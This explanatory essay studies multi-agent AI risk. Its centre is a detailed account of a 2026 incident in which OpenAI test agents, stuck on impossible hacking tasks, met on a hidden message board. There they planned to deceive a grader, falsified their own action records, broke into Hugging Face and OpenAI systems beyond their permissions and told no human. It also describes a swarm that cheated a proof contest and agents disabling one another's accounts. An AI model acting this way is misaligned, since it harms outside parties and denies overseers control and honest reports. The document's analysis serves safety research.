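The DeepMind researchers doubt that repairing checkers would be enough, because determined agents can keep looking for new flaws. They suggest learning from Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who studied how communities manage shared resources such as fisheries and irrigation systems. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) defines such a resource as one that is hard to stop people from using and that shrinks with use. Each user has a reason to take too much, even though everyone loses if the resource runs out.

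In *Governing the Commons* (1990), Ostrom identified eight principles that long-lasting arrangements tended to follow and failed ones tended to violate. *Addressing Negative Commons Governance with Positive Commons Principles* (2026) describes several of them, including clear limits on who may use a shared resource, monitoring of users, and an accessible way to settle disputes. The DeepMind proposal emphasises two others, rules that members help to set and graduated sanctions.

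Graduated sanctions are penalties that depend on the seriousness and circumstances of the offence. Other users, or officials accountable to the users, may impose them. In a swarm, an agent might lose credit for a problem after its first false proof, and lose access to the library after repeated offences. Starting with a small penalty limits the harm of punishing an agent for an honest mistake. Swift penalties might also have influenced the agents that began to cheat because they thought the warning was a bluff.

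If the agents had also been able to help set the rules, the objectors could have proposed reopening the affected problems and put it to a vote. That would at least have alerted the 62 per cent that hadn't noticed anything wrong. The swarm would still have had no leader, but a binding vote would have given it a central way to act coherently. Such a vote would move some control from individual members to the group, so the overseer would still need a way to overrule it.

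The researchers also want agents to have open channels that people monitor. The Indian Express quotes their argument that depriving agents of legitimate channels encourages them to set up hidden ones. Clark describes a possible example, in which agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's left 18,000 posts on a German wiki during a task meant to give them read-only internet access. In the DeepMind swarm, open channels helped the exploit spread but also allowed some agents to discover the cheating and warn others.

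Ostrom's principles may not transfer easily to AI agents. People who share a fishery often have to live with one another for years, so a bad reputation or a small fine can matter a lot. An agent whose run lasts less than two hours may have little to lose. Agents could also misuse the power to punish. When Anthropic gave three Claude agents conflicting goals, they disabled one another's accounts, though no rule allowed it.

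Reading a proof doesn't use it up, so a library of proofs also differs from a fishery. The set of unsolved problems is more like a fishery, since each accepted answer left one fewer for the other agents. A shared library still needs rules about who can add to it and how to correct mistakes. *Governed Collaborative Memory as Artificial Selection in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) applies Ostrom's ideas to the memory agents share. In its design, entries are checked before they are added, and a person or formal process settles disputes. The paper presents this design as a hypothesis and doesn't claim to prove it is the best.

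There is some direct evidence that AI agents can benefit from making their own rules. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) tested five language-model agents sharing a simulated fishery. In each round, the agents chose how many fish to catch, discussed possible rules, wrote them as short computer programs and voted on them. Any rule that passed stayed in force in later rounds. Self-government helped the group survive when fish were plentiful, but not when they were fatally scarce. In the harshest version, fishing alone could not support all five agents, so no limit on catches could have saved everyone.

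This is encouraging but limited evidence for the DeepMind proposal. The fishery had five agents, not 100, and the benefit came from making rules in general, so it doesn't show that graduated penalties would stop agents from exploiting a flaw. The mathematical contest may have been closer to the scarce fishery than the plentiful one, because the researchers let only one agent get credit for each problem. If they had kept each problem open until other agents had checked the accepted proof, cheats would have gained much less from being first.

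## The 2026 Hugging Face incident

The agents in Google DeepMind's experiment cheated in a shared contest that researchers had set up. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing and meant to keep apart found one another. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, though no person had told them to.

Most of what outsiders know comes from two accounts published on 26 August. One is a technical report by OpenAI. The other is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), three researchers from the AI safety nonprofits METR and Redwood Research. It reconstructs the episode from the agents' messages, actions and written reasoning.

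### A message board for agents meant to work alone

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test with 898 hacking tasks. In each task, an agent has to use one specified software flaw to retrieve a hidden string, called a flag, as proof that it got in. From 7 July, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on the test. Each was supposed to work alone and without internet access. About 95 per cent of the agents that later took part in the attack ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

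Some of the tasks were impossible because the specified flaw gave no way to reach the flag. One agent, which came to call itself PHASEONE10841, worked for hours before concluding that its task was impossible. It had noticed that other agents were using the same internal service to download software, and that it could leave text there for them to find. On the evening of 8 July, it posted a request for help. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

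Within hours, the agents had found a way to work out the flag for any task without solving it. Some had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that a grader would read the record of their actions and fail any agent that had not used the specified flaw. They therefore set out to deceive the grader. Some tried to learn how the grading worked, some tried to make the software they were attacking easier to break into, and others worked on falsifying the record of what they had done.

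### A successor, mailboxes and vetoes

About ten hours after the board began, an agent arrived with the same impossible task as the founder and a much larger computing budget. The founder sent it a file of findings and unfinished projects, reasoning that it could take over the research. This successor decided to delegate, "not own everything", and sent other agents hundreds of assignments. Many of those agents passed parts of their work on to others. Wijk and colleagues picked 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work that originated with the successor.

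The agents also invented ways to organise themselves. On 9 July one of them set up a personal mailbox on the board and announced it, but nobody posted there. Five hours later another agent, which apparently didn't know about the first attempt, had the same idea because the main list of messages had grown too long. This time other agents copied it. Unlike the language models in the naming game, the second agent considered the existing convention and chose to propose a new one.

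Other conventions dealt with conflict. An agent could name itself the owner of a job, post HOLD to ask others to wait, or post VETO to object to a plan. In one team, the only agent allowed to change a shared file stopped responding, and the file disappeared. A teammate had a copy but hesitated to break the rule. It looked up what the team had done in a similar case, announced a countdown so that others could object, and then restored the file. When the owner returned, it thanked the teammate. The chance to object could also be a formality, as when another agent announced a riskier plan, allowed about 40 seconds for a veto and went ahead when none came.

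On 13 July an agent posted under another's name by mistake and set off an action that nobody wanted. Agents then began adding digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce, to their messages. By the end of the day 19 agents had published their public keys and sent a total of 429 signed messages, but at least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

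### Agents that risked their own tasks

OpenAI's system shut each agent down once it had submitted an answer, so no agent could tell the others how its answer had been graded. Some agents volunteered for experiments that might get their grading results to the board after they had been shut down. Others tested ways to tamper with their environment. An experiment that went wrong could end the volunteer's run and make it fail its task. One agent announced a risky test, started it and posted nothing more, and the others warned against repeating it.

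The successor appointed recruiters to look for agents with little budget left. Some recruiters put a lot of pressure on these agents. When one volunteer tried to delay, another agent told it that it had no score left to lose and that the result would save hundreds of others. In its reasoning, the volunteer mentioned a gut feeling against throwing away its remaining budget, but it appears to have gone ahead.

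Agents often had less to lose from these sacrifices than it appears. Those that had already seen their flag by cheating called themselves "poisoned", because they expected the grader to find the evidence and fail them whatever they did next. The agent that first proposed one of these experiments later backed out of its own after deciding that the danger to its task was too great. Still, Wijk and colleagues did not see the free-riding they might have expected, and many agents shared discoveries that did nothing for their own tasks.

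The experiments produced some results, including part of the command that started the grading, which no agent working alone could have learned and passed on. But the agents never found a general way to get past the grader they imagined. The investigators could not tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction.

### The attack

The founder had suggested that private data on Hugging Face might hold clues. On 10 July an agent that had taken up the search found working login credentials exposed on the internet and shared them. Early the next morning, it got private data from Hugging Face's servers. A second agent reproduced the method and posted it, and hundreds of others stopped their other work to join in. That afternoon an agent called JAN183411 ran its own commands on a Hugging Face server and began to coordinate the attack. More than 90 per cent of 533 agents already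 active on the board took part. They ran commands on dozens of servers and copied four private code repositories.

*Deviant Machines* (2026) notes that accounts of the agents' motive differ. Hugging Face concluded that the agents were after the solutions to the test, while Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly wanted to learn how the grader worked so that they could trick it. The evidence is consistent with both. Of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, 97 cited getting information about the grader or access to it as a reason, and 89 hoped to find solutions or records of earlier attempts. When the investigators' software picked one main motive for each agent, it classified about 60 per cent as wanting to understand the grader and about 30 per cent as wanting solutions or records, though the two motives are hard to separate.

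### Whether anyone was in charge

*OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) describes the successor as the "one lead agent" behind the concealment. The successor was the most prominent coordinator, but Wijk and colleagues estimate that it sent only about 10 per cent of all assignments while it was active. Its share fell from about 20 per cent on 9 July to about 5 per cent by 11 July, when others were directing the attack. It contributed some assignments to the attack but seems to have stopped pursuing it when they turned up nothing useful.

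The 10 per cent figure understates the successor's influence, since it leaves out work that other agents delegated on the successor's behalf. A person who gave a tenth of a company's orders, to people who then gave orders of their own, might well be running the company. But the successor could not make anyone obey, and the largest project on the board started without it. The group had several leaders at different times, and none of them directed the whole group.

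It is harder to say whether some other central mechanism kept the group coherent. HOLD and VETO look like procedures for settling disputes, and agents often respected them, but nothing made them binding. In one message OpenAI published, an agent complains that another kept blocking a shared queue and had "ignored our pause requests". *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI's summary of its findings, describes the swarm as "not a perfectly coherent intelligence".

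The agents probably kept to one broad purpose because they started with the same problem. Nearly all wanted to pass a test that they thought they could not pass honestly, so a general way to fool the grader would have helped each of them. The group therefore did not need a goal that its members lacked. Some agents did drift from their own tasks towards collecting access and tools for the "collective". This sort of behaviour underlies the argument that rogue swarms will develop more ambitious goals. But nobody has run a causal test on this group, such as telling the agents that the flag alone was enough. If they had then submitted their answers and stopped, their individual goals would have explained the group's behaviour well.

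### What the members understood

Submitting the right flag was in fact enough for full marks, because OpenAI's version of the test had no grader that read the agents' records. The agents had spent days attacking another company without improving their scores.

The agents did not correct this mistake by talking to one another. They had pooled a lot of information, but none of them knew how OpenAI had set up the grading, so the truth was not distributed knowledge within the group. The board may have made things worse, because newcomers learned about the supposed check from agents that were already sure of it. OpenAI's staff could have settled the question in a sentence if they had known the agents were asking it.

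The founder also did not know that another group of agents had started a smaller board about five hours earlier. When replies to its message arrived, it apparently concluded that many agents had discovered messaging at the same moment. It did not fully grasp that its post had drawn them together.

The agents understood the ethics of the attack much better. Wijk and colleagues found that they often recognised the attack as outside their task, and found no case where an agent decided it was part of the test. One agent acknowledged that the attack was outside its task, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another stopped because it had no permission to harm real systems, but resumed when a fellow agent posted GO with a six-minute deadline. It treated the message as authorisation, though the sender had no more authority than it did.

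A few agents refused. One called the break-in "clearly unethical" and would not join, and some tried to stop the transfer of private data. Another agent asked the board whether it could email the owner of a dataset to request access. A second agent vetoed this as manipulation of a real person, and the first obeyed. Members could sometimes block a particular step, but the wider attack continued.

None of the agents told a human. In about 1,300 transcripts, the investigators found only three to six agents that considered doing so. Some thought reporting was not their job, and others saw no way to do it and did not look for one. By contrast, the agents that objected in the DeepMind swarm sent complaints.

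### What OpenAI noticed at the time

OpenAI had several chances to discover the agents' cooperation before the attack. The table compares what its staff noticed with what the two investigations later established.

| Dates in 2026 | What OpenAI noticed | What investigators later found |
|---|---|---|
| May | Late in the month, one team saw an agent using a message board and agents getting forbidden internet access | Agents in training had been leaving notes for one another since 12 May |
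| 26–27 June | An alert led staff to an improvised board, but they let the test continue | Agents had gained administrator control of the shared software service |
| 4–7 July | The service failed; staff found the intrusion, rebuilt the service and restarted testing | Heavy agent activity had caused the failure, and the rebuild had erased the agents' board |
| 8–13 July | OpenAI did not know about the attack on Hugging Face | About 1,200 agents used a new board, and about 700 joined the attack |
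| 16–20 July | Hugging Face announced a break-in on the 16th; an alert on the 19th led OpenAI to its own agents by the 20th | Agents had also been attacking OpenAI's internal systems |

The information existed inside the company, but the leaders who handled the July failure did not know that the board existed or why it mattered. They repaired the service without changing what led agents to communicate, and agents were leaving each other messages again about a day after testing resumed. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the break-in had exposed any of OpenAI's data.

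Looking at agents one at a time might not have revealed the danger either. *OpenAI-HuggingFace* (2026), which reproduces parts of the incident, argues that safety tests usually look for one kind of bad behaviour in one agent's run. Some of the steps in the incident, such as leaving a file in a shared service or asking a stranger for help, were minor on their own but became serious when thousands of runs built on one another.

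### How it ended

At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the board, including JAN183411, stopped at once. Wijk and colleagues think that some outside process stopped them, but do not know what it was. All 11 of the agents that the analysis ranked as the attack's main coordinators had stopped by early that day, and activity on the board then fell sharply. The fall is weak evidence that the group depended on its leaders, because many ordinary members stopped at the same time.

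Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July. Some of them took their failed logins for a temporary fault and decided to wait. Other agents then spent days working their way into OpenAI's internal systems. At 12:03 on 19 July, OpenAI received an alert about unusual activity. Agents then gained administrator control of a research cluster before staff began stopping the tests at 17:37. By the next day OpenAI had blocked the test from running, and by 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the research model.

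OpenAI could therefore switch off every member of the collective, and it succeeded when it tried. But it lacked fuller control, because it could not stop the group in time. Switching agents off also did not remove everything they had made, and later agents could use what remained. On 19 July, agents running on a different model found material that earlier agents had left in the shared service and used it to regain administrator access.

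Earlier action would probably have worked. OpenAI says its current system for monitoring agents' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. That estimate comes from applying an improved monitor to a known incident, so it may overstate the monitor's performance. But it fits the rest of the record, in which agents discussed their plans openly and rarely tried to hide them from people.

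### Why the agents cooperated

One explanation is that the agents were nearly identical. *Liquid intelligence* argues that an agent dealing with a copy of itself has a strong reason to cooperate, because choosing to cooperate makes the copy more likely to do the same. Sameness may also explain why agents so quickly understood one another's cryptic messages. But sameness alone cannot be enough, since rival copies of Anthropic's Claude sabotaged each other. The OpenAI agents, by contrast, had compatible goals. GPT-5.6 Sol agents also joined in, although most of the others ran on a different model.

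OpenAI gives more weight to training. It had taught its models to divide tasks among several agents through an approved tool, and it believes the habit spread to situations without the tool. In one training run behind the research model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed fairly flat, but serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. *Reward sacrifice in the Hugging Face incident may generalize* similarly suggests that the volunteers' behaviour could come from training that rewards a whole group, which could teach an agent to accept a lower score for itself. Ordinary cheating for a higher score would not explain that sacrifice. The hypothesis is plausible, but the "poisoned" agents are a weak test of it because they thought they had little left to lose.

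The problem extends beyond OpenAI's models. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute saw copies of Anthropic's Mythos 5 coordinate across separate test runs through public code repositories. An explanation based on one company's training would have to cover this case too, unless the two cases are different phenomena.

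Impossible tasks clearly contributed. None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. Part of this gap may exist because agents stop once they solve their task, so those that cannot solve it have longer to find the board. OpenAI did find that agents with more room to reason were more likely to take part.

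A later experiment supports the link between being stuck and asking for help. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) describes a swarm in which half the agents could not finish their tasks. One line in their configuration listing a shared board was enough for the agents to start coordinating on it, though nobody had assigned it to them. The experiment reproduces only the first step of the incident, in which agents asked for help with an impossible task, and not the later decision to attack another company.

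The last explanation is that OpenAI had turned off or left out many safeguards to measure what the models could do. The agents ran without the filters, instructions and automatic reviews that its customers' agents have, and nobody was monitoring their reasoning. In a test after the incident, adding the usual ChatGPT software and instructions reduced the models' tendency to break into infrastructure more than 100-fold in some cases. Better instructions might therefore have prevented the attack, as well as making it easier to catch. However, OpenAI ran this test itself, and the result may not hold for an agent that has already met hundreds of others urging it on. Forlini notes that OpenAI also left the agents' original prompt out of its report.

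These explanations are largely compatible. Agents stuck on impossible tasks looked for another way to succeed, and a shared service let them meet. Their training probably made them quick to cooperate, and the lack of safeguards let them do so for days. How much each factor mattered is still unknown. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators to be able to run ablation tests, in which they remove part of a model's training data and see whether the behaviour changes. Such a test could show whether agents with no training in teamwork would still have answered the founder's message.

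### The limits of the investigation

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI. They took no payment beyond free use of OpenAI's models, but the company decided which dates and questions they could cover and could remove non-public information from their report. Their remit excluded how the behaviour arose in training, how well the safeguards worked and what happened after 13 July. They could not query the research model because OpenAI had closed off access to it.

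They estimate that the final set of transcripts covers a little over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the board, up from about 30 per cent in an earlier set. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts, an agent falsified part of the record of its own actions. The falsifications they found were small, obvious tests, but more skilful ones would have been harder to detect.

No team could have read all this in six days, so the investigators had agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, do most of the analysis. In The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, Wijk calls the analysis "very credulous" because it often adopted the rogue agents' view of what they were doing. The investigators checked what they could by hand but warn that their report may make the rogue agents seem better coordinated and better intentioned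 than they were. The figures for motives and for the successor's share of assignments depend on this kind of automated sorting.

The investigators took time to establish even basic facts. They first thought that "PHASEONE" in the messages meant a stage of a large project. They learned only on their third visit that it was an agent's name, which usually referred to the successor.

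## How three arguments about AI collectives compare

The attack on Hugging Face could support several worries about groups of AI agents. The agents pooled their discoveries, some began gathering access for the "collective", and they kept going for days before anyone stopped them.

Three arguments lie behind these worries, and someone can accept any one of them and reject the other two. The collective-intelligence argument is that limited agents may together reach general ability. The emergent-agency argument is that a group may acquire goals that none of its members has. The loss-of-control argument is that people may lose control of a group that has no goals of its own.

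### General ability without a general agent

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that can do any task people routinely do. According to the collective-intelligence argument, it may first appear in a group:

1. Each agent does some tasks well and does others badly or at too high a cost.
2. Different agents have different strengths, which between them cover nearly every task.
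3. Agents can find one another and pass on work cheaply and reliably.
4. Therefore, a group of agents may reach general ability before any of its members does.

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) calls such a group a patchwork AGI. The paper's example is a financial report that no single agent could produce. One agent takes the request and asks a second to search for news and company filings. A third extracts the revenue and profit figures, a fourth writes code to analyse the trend, and the first combines the results.

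They expect such groups partly because the most powerful model is too expensive for most jobs, so businesses buy cheaper, specialised agents and look for ways to connect them. Common message standards make agents easier to connect. If connecting them stays slow or expensive, premise 3 fails and general ability takes longer to emerge.

Premise 1 has weakened since 2025. Most models then failed at software tasks that would take a person more than about three hours, but agents now often finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. If one agent could do everything at a reasonable price, nobody would need a patchwork.

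One version of the argument does not need premise 1. In *AGIs as collectives*, Ngo (2020) imagines a group whose members are each generally intelligent and may start as copies of one model. They divide up the work and share what they learn, so the group can do more than any single member. Ngo compares this with how humans, from a chimpanzee's point of view, took over the world. It took millions of people building on one another's discoveries, because no single human was clever enough to do it alone.

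Premise 2 is also less demanding than it looks. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) describes general ability as a range of AI services, such as translation or driving, that includes developing new services. The range doesn't have to cover every task at the start, because the system can develop the missing services.

These collectives need not be leaderless. In one of Drexler's examples, a developer collects records from a thousand self-driving cars, trains the software on them and updates every car, so the cars gain as much experience in a day as one car would in a thousand days. The financial report example also has a coordinating agent. Tomašev and colleagues say it is "not inconceivable" that agents could manage without one by borrowing or buying skills from each other.

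The argument also doesn't require the agents to be ignorant, since every agent working on the report could know what it was for. Outsiders might be slower to notice what the group could do, because there would be no particular day when a single system passed a test of general ability. Tomašev and colleagues suggest tracking the hardest tasks that groups can do but their members can't do alone, and looking for clusters of agents that keep working together.

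### Why companies are not superintelligent

Companies already combine the abilities of thousands of people, yet they have not become superintelligent. Eliezer Yudkowsky argues in Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences* that this is because companies far outperform individuals only at tasks that many people can work on in parallel. Boeing can design a much better airliner than any one of its engineers could. But if a company the size of Microsoft had entered a Go tournament in 2010, it would have picked its best player and played little better than that person.

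Yudkowsky thinks companies often act less cleverly than their smartest employee because company strategy is more like Go than like aircraft design. They also can't think faster than the people in them. AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent* similarly acknowledges that companies are superintelligent only in a limited sense. It notes that the philosopher Nick Bostrom reserves the term "collective superintelligence" for groups much more powerful than any human group today.

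AI agents may escape some of these limits. Tomašev and colleagues point out that agents can exchange far more information than people can, and that one coordinator could deal with every agent directly instead of through layers of managers. Arbital lists fast thinking and perfectly cooperative copies among the advantages a hostile AI would have over a company, and a swarm could have both.

However, better communication doesn't fully solve the Go problem, because some tasks need one mind to hold all the relevant information at once. Ngo accepts that a person with a brain twice as large would be much cleverer than two people working together. Similarly, in experiments, AI teams do well at searching for software flaws but often do no better than a single agent on questions that require a chain of reasoning. The collective-intelligence argument is therefore stronger for research and engineering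 than for strategy.

### From abilities to goals

The emergent-agency argument concerns what a group pursues, not how much it can do:

1. Agents influence what other agents do and want.
2. These interactions can make a group behave as if it had a goal that no member holds.
3. The group keeps pursuing that goal when its circumstances change.
4. Therefore, giving every agent safe goals does not guarantee that the group's goal is safe.

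*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, the 2025 paper by Lewis Hammond and colleagues, warns about goals that "cannot be ascribed to any individual", which includes the possibility that a leaderless collective acts beyond its members' understanding or control. The argument doesn't assume that the group has superior ability, since a group could pursue its goal badly. It may not require a central part that keeps the group coherent either. Under the formal test of agency, five polluting countries acted as one agent without a leader or a vote.

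Drexler doubts that premise 2 is usually true. There is no standard way to combine the goals of several agents into one. Some agents are useful because they disagree, as when one proposes a plan and another looks for faults in it. A client can also consult one agent and then its competitor, which would make no sense if they were a single agent.

These are good reasons to think a group goal is not inevitable, but Drexler accepts that one could emerge by accident. His strongest safeguard applies to services that work as fixed functions, which, unlike today's agents, cannot negotiate or adapt to another agent's purposes.

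It can also be hard to say whether a system is one agent or several. In a reply to Ngo, Donald Hobson suggests imagining that someone cuts every cable between two sets of computers. If both sides keep pursuing goals, there were two agents. But Hobson thinks many real systems would be ambiguous mixtures, so the answer may depend on why someone is asking.

### Whether swarms become more ambitious

William Anderson of the Cooperative AI Foundation argues that rogue swarms will tend to have more ambitious goals than the agents that form them. He describes three ways this could happen, which he calls formation, drift and selection.

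How a swarm forms depends on which agents look for help. An agent with an ambitious goal needs more computing power and access, so it has more reason to recruit others. Suppose 100 of 1,000 agents have ambitious goals. If half of them look for partners but only 5 per cent of the other 900 do, 50 ambitious agents and 45 others will be looking. The ambitious agents are 10 per cent of the population but 53 per cent of those trying to form a swarm, although no agent has changed its goal.

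Drift happens inside a swarm. If agents sometimes pick up new goals, those with ambitious goals will try harder to influence the others, so ambitious goals may spread. Selection acts on whole swarms, because each time developers shut some down, the swarms best at hiding and persisting are more likely to survive.

Anderson calls the evidence from the Hugging Face incident mixed. Agents mainly sought help when they were stuck, which fits his account of formation. But he notes that the swarm stayed focused on an unambitious goal, so there was little sign of drift. He points out that agents rebuilt their message board after OpenAI had unknowingly erased it. This is weak evidence for selection, because new agents with the same impossible tasks could have found the same solution without inheriting anything from the earlier group. A persistent goal also need not be ambitious, since a swarm could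 persist in trying to cheat on a test.

All three mechanisms begin with a goal that some agent already has. They might explain why a swarm is more dangerous than a typical agent, but not how it could acquire a goal that none of its members holds. Anderson offers two readings of the incident. Contact with the swarm may have made each agent behave worse, or the swarm may count as an agent that was less aligned with its developers' intentions than its members were. The first reading is enough to explain most of what happened.

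### Teams that lose their members' restraint

Employees can limit what their company does. Arbital notes that even tobacco companies are made up of people who might object to being turned into paperclips, the outcome in a standard example of a disastrous AI goal. Some AI agents also object to harmful plans, but the study of AI organisations by Shen and colleagues suggests that their teammates may ignore these objections.

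Shen and colleagues took ten consulting tasks from enforcement cases brought by US federal agencies. In one, the client wanted to increase a regional bank's profits, a goal that had led Countrywide Financial into discriminatory lending and a $335 million settlement. Agents with roles such as research director, cost specialist and web-search intern emailed each other to work on a proposal. In two further tasks, teams wrote software. One program recommended news articles from a collection where false stories attracted more views. The other selected which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, when treating a patient cost eight times as much as sending them home.

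An AI model graded the consulting proposals against the principles Anthropic publishes for Claude. People who rated 74 of the proposals in a blind test agreed that the teams did worse. On a scale from 0 to 1, their ethics ratings averaged 0.38 for teams and 0.72 for single agents.

The transcripts suggest two causes. When a manager divided up a task, ethical limits tended to disappear unless they were written into the smaller tasks. Agents preparing financial projections did not think about the proposal's wider effects, while an agent working alone had to consider the whole plan. Agents with broader roles raised concerns, but others ignored their emails and then stopped writing to them. In one news task, an agent proposed a method that favoured misinformation, and a second agent approved the method despite having written a more balanced program itself.

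Careful training of each agent did not make the team safe, which supports the conclusion of the emergent-agency argument. But the client supplied the goal, so the results do not support the argument's second premise.

Leadership seems to have made little difference. Across 90 consulting teams of 3 to 16 agents, some with a hierarchy and others without, the ethics gap did not depend strongly on the team's structure. The choice of model mattered more. With Opus 4.5 instead of Opus 4.1, the gap fell from 0.48 to 0.05 on the consulting tasks and almost vanished on the sepsis task, but it stayed at 0.14 on the news task. The GPT models showed no consistent gap, though GPT-4.1 scored poorly even when it worked alone. Better training of individual agents can therefore solve much of the problem, but developers can't count on it for every task.

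### Losing control to no one in particular

The loss-of-control argument does without a group goal:

1. Some pressure, such as competition, rewards actions that reduce human control.
2. If one participant refuses to take such an action, another takes it instead.
3. People cannot remove the pressure or restrain everyone in time.
4. Therefore, people may lose control even if no agent or group is trying to take it from them.

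Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, studies processes that tend to turn out the same way no matter which agents carry out the steps. His everyday example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person gets distracted, the others keep going and that person catches up. Different people may lead at different times. Persuading the whole group to eat elsewhere can be easier than keeping one person away.

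Critch's main story is about what he calls the production web. Companies start using software to do their managers' work, and those that hold back lose business, so automation spreads. The automated companies trade with one another so quickly that they stop using human-run banks, and regulators can no longer follow what they are doing. For a while people enjoy plenty of cheap goods. Eventually the companies use up the farmland, water and oxygen that people need and machines don't.

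Critch then changes who does what in each version of the story. In one, software replaces engineers before managers. In another, banks automate to keep up, and countries relax their rules to attract the new companies. The ending is the same because competition rewards faster production, whoever provides it. Critch avoids calling this process an agent because he thinks the term would confuse more than it would help. He chose the endings himself, so the stories show how such a process might work but not how likely it is.

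The share of an economy's output produced without human checks depends heavily on how large an advantage companies gain by dropping them. Suppose companies with human checks produce 90 per cent of the output and grow by 5 per cent a year, while companies without them produce the other 10 per cent and grow by 15 per cent. After 50 years, the companies without checks produce 91 per cent of the output, even if no company ever changes its policy. If they grew by 5.1 per cent instead, they would still produce only about 10 per cent.

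*When AIs Become Unruly Swarms* (Bariach and Law, 2026) shows how such an advantage can also change behaviour. In its example, 100 fishing boats hear a warning about whales and 90 turn back. The other 10 return with a full catch. Next time, fewer captains may turn back, even though none of them cares less about whales. Fines and reputation help to prevent this among people, but Bariach and Law argue that AI agents do not yet have an equivalent.

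*Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) applies similar reasoning to the whole of society. Companies and governments serve people partly because they need them as workers, customers and taxpayers. If AI takes over those roles, institutions have less reason to listen to people, and people have less power to make them. For example, a government that raises most of its money from automated companies depends less on its citizens. Changes in the economy, culture and politics could reinforce one another until they were effectively irreversible.

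The argument doesn't depend on the group being highly capable or its members being ignorant. The trading programs in the Flash Crash followed fairly simple rules. In one of Critch's versions, people understand the danger and ask their governments to shut the companies down, but the governments can't find a way to do so without a civil war.

### Whether people would let it happen

Critics of the production web ask why any company's AI would let its own shareholders die, since an AI properly aligned with them would protect their food and air. A defender can reply that alignment comes in degrees and that competition reduces it. A board might want its automated chief executive to consult it regularly, find that this makes the company slower than its rivals, and tell the AI to stop asking. Every board might prefer that all the companies slow down together. The companies would then have failed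 to bargain with each other, though each AI would also be serving its owners less well than before.

Arbital explains that ordinary companies rarely get that far because they face rivals, governments and a public that can think as fast as they do, and because courts can punish managers personally. Both protections would weaken if software made most decisions, since it could act faster than a government and prison would not deter it.

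In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) argues that stories of gradual disempowerment leave out opposition, so they include feedback that makes matters worse but none that slows the process. He compares expectations about AI to a bank run, in which customers who believe their bank will fail can cause it to fail by withdrawing their money. People who expect AI to take away their influence might likewise organise against it before it does. Jedlička uses "social singularity" to mean an upheaval caused by the expectation of advanced AI.

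This seriously challenges premise 3, because a society that notices a threat early may be able to change the rules for everyone. But opposition sometimes fails, and Jedlička expects it to cause conflict. He gives more reason to doubt that the decline would be smooth than to expect a safe outcome.

Other critics question whether the result would be bad. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that handing decisions to well-aligned AI might lead to better ones, since people are often selfish or incompetent. It also asks why people couldn't deal with problems as they arose. The answer to both points depends on whether people can reverse the decisions they delegate, because those who can have kept control in the sense that matters here.

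*Preconditions of gradual disempowerment* questions whether today's institutions serve people as well as the argument assumes. If institutions already respond poorly to people, people may have less control to lose, but there may also be less feedback to correct a decline.

A commenter on *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI* suggests that corrigible AI would solve the problem because people could always correct it. The multi-agent off-switch game gives one reason to doubt this, since agents that are corrigible alone may not be corrigible together. Another is that an AI that obeys a company's managers gives no control to anyone outside the company, and competition may push the managers to use it in ways they would rather avoid.

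### Limited agents as a safeguard

Some researchers think that groups of limited agents would be safer than one powerful system. Hyland, Jarne Ornia and colleagues, in *Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent*, propose giving each agent a narrow job and only the information and tools it needs. For example, no single office assistant should be able to read private data, open untrusted web pages and also send messages outside the company, because a malicious page could then instruct it to leak the data.

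Such a group might also be easier to inspect. Developers could read the messages between agents, trace a failure to one agent, and repair it without rebuilding the rest. Ngo likewise hopes that members of a group will use a common language, which people could read more easily than the internal workings of a single AI. He suggests limiting how much the members can send. Hobson replies that agents with little room for messages will compress them, and well-compressed text looks like random noise to anyone who can't decode it.

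Dividing work among limited agents can also hide the work's purpose from them. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a hacking group called GTG-1002 had used Claude for espionage. Anderson writes that the hackers split the operation into harmless-looking tasks and gave them to separate agents, none of which saw enough of the operation to refuse. Shen and colleagues' consulting teams lost sight of ethics in a similar way, though no one intended it.

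Limits on what an agent may do are therefore more clearly useful than limits on what it knows. Developers could deny a coding agent access to the internet and still tell it what the whole project is for, so that it can object. Telling it would give up some privacy, and would not help if the other agents ignored the objection.

Hyland and colleagues accept that limited agents could collude and that the design makes a system less generally capable for the same computing power. They also warn that a coordinator with unlimited information and tools would bring back the single powerful system they want to avoid. Their proposal is most persuasive where developers can enforce the boundaries between agents. OpenAI also meant its agents to work separately, but a shared software service let them find one another.

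### Markets and institutions as a safeguard

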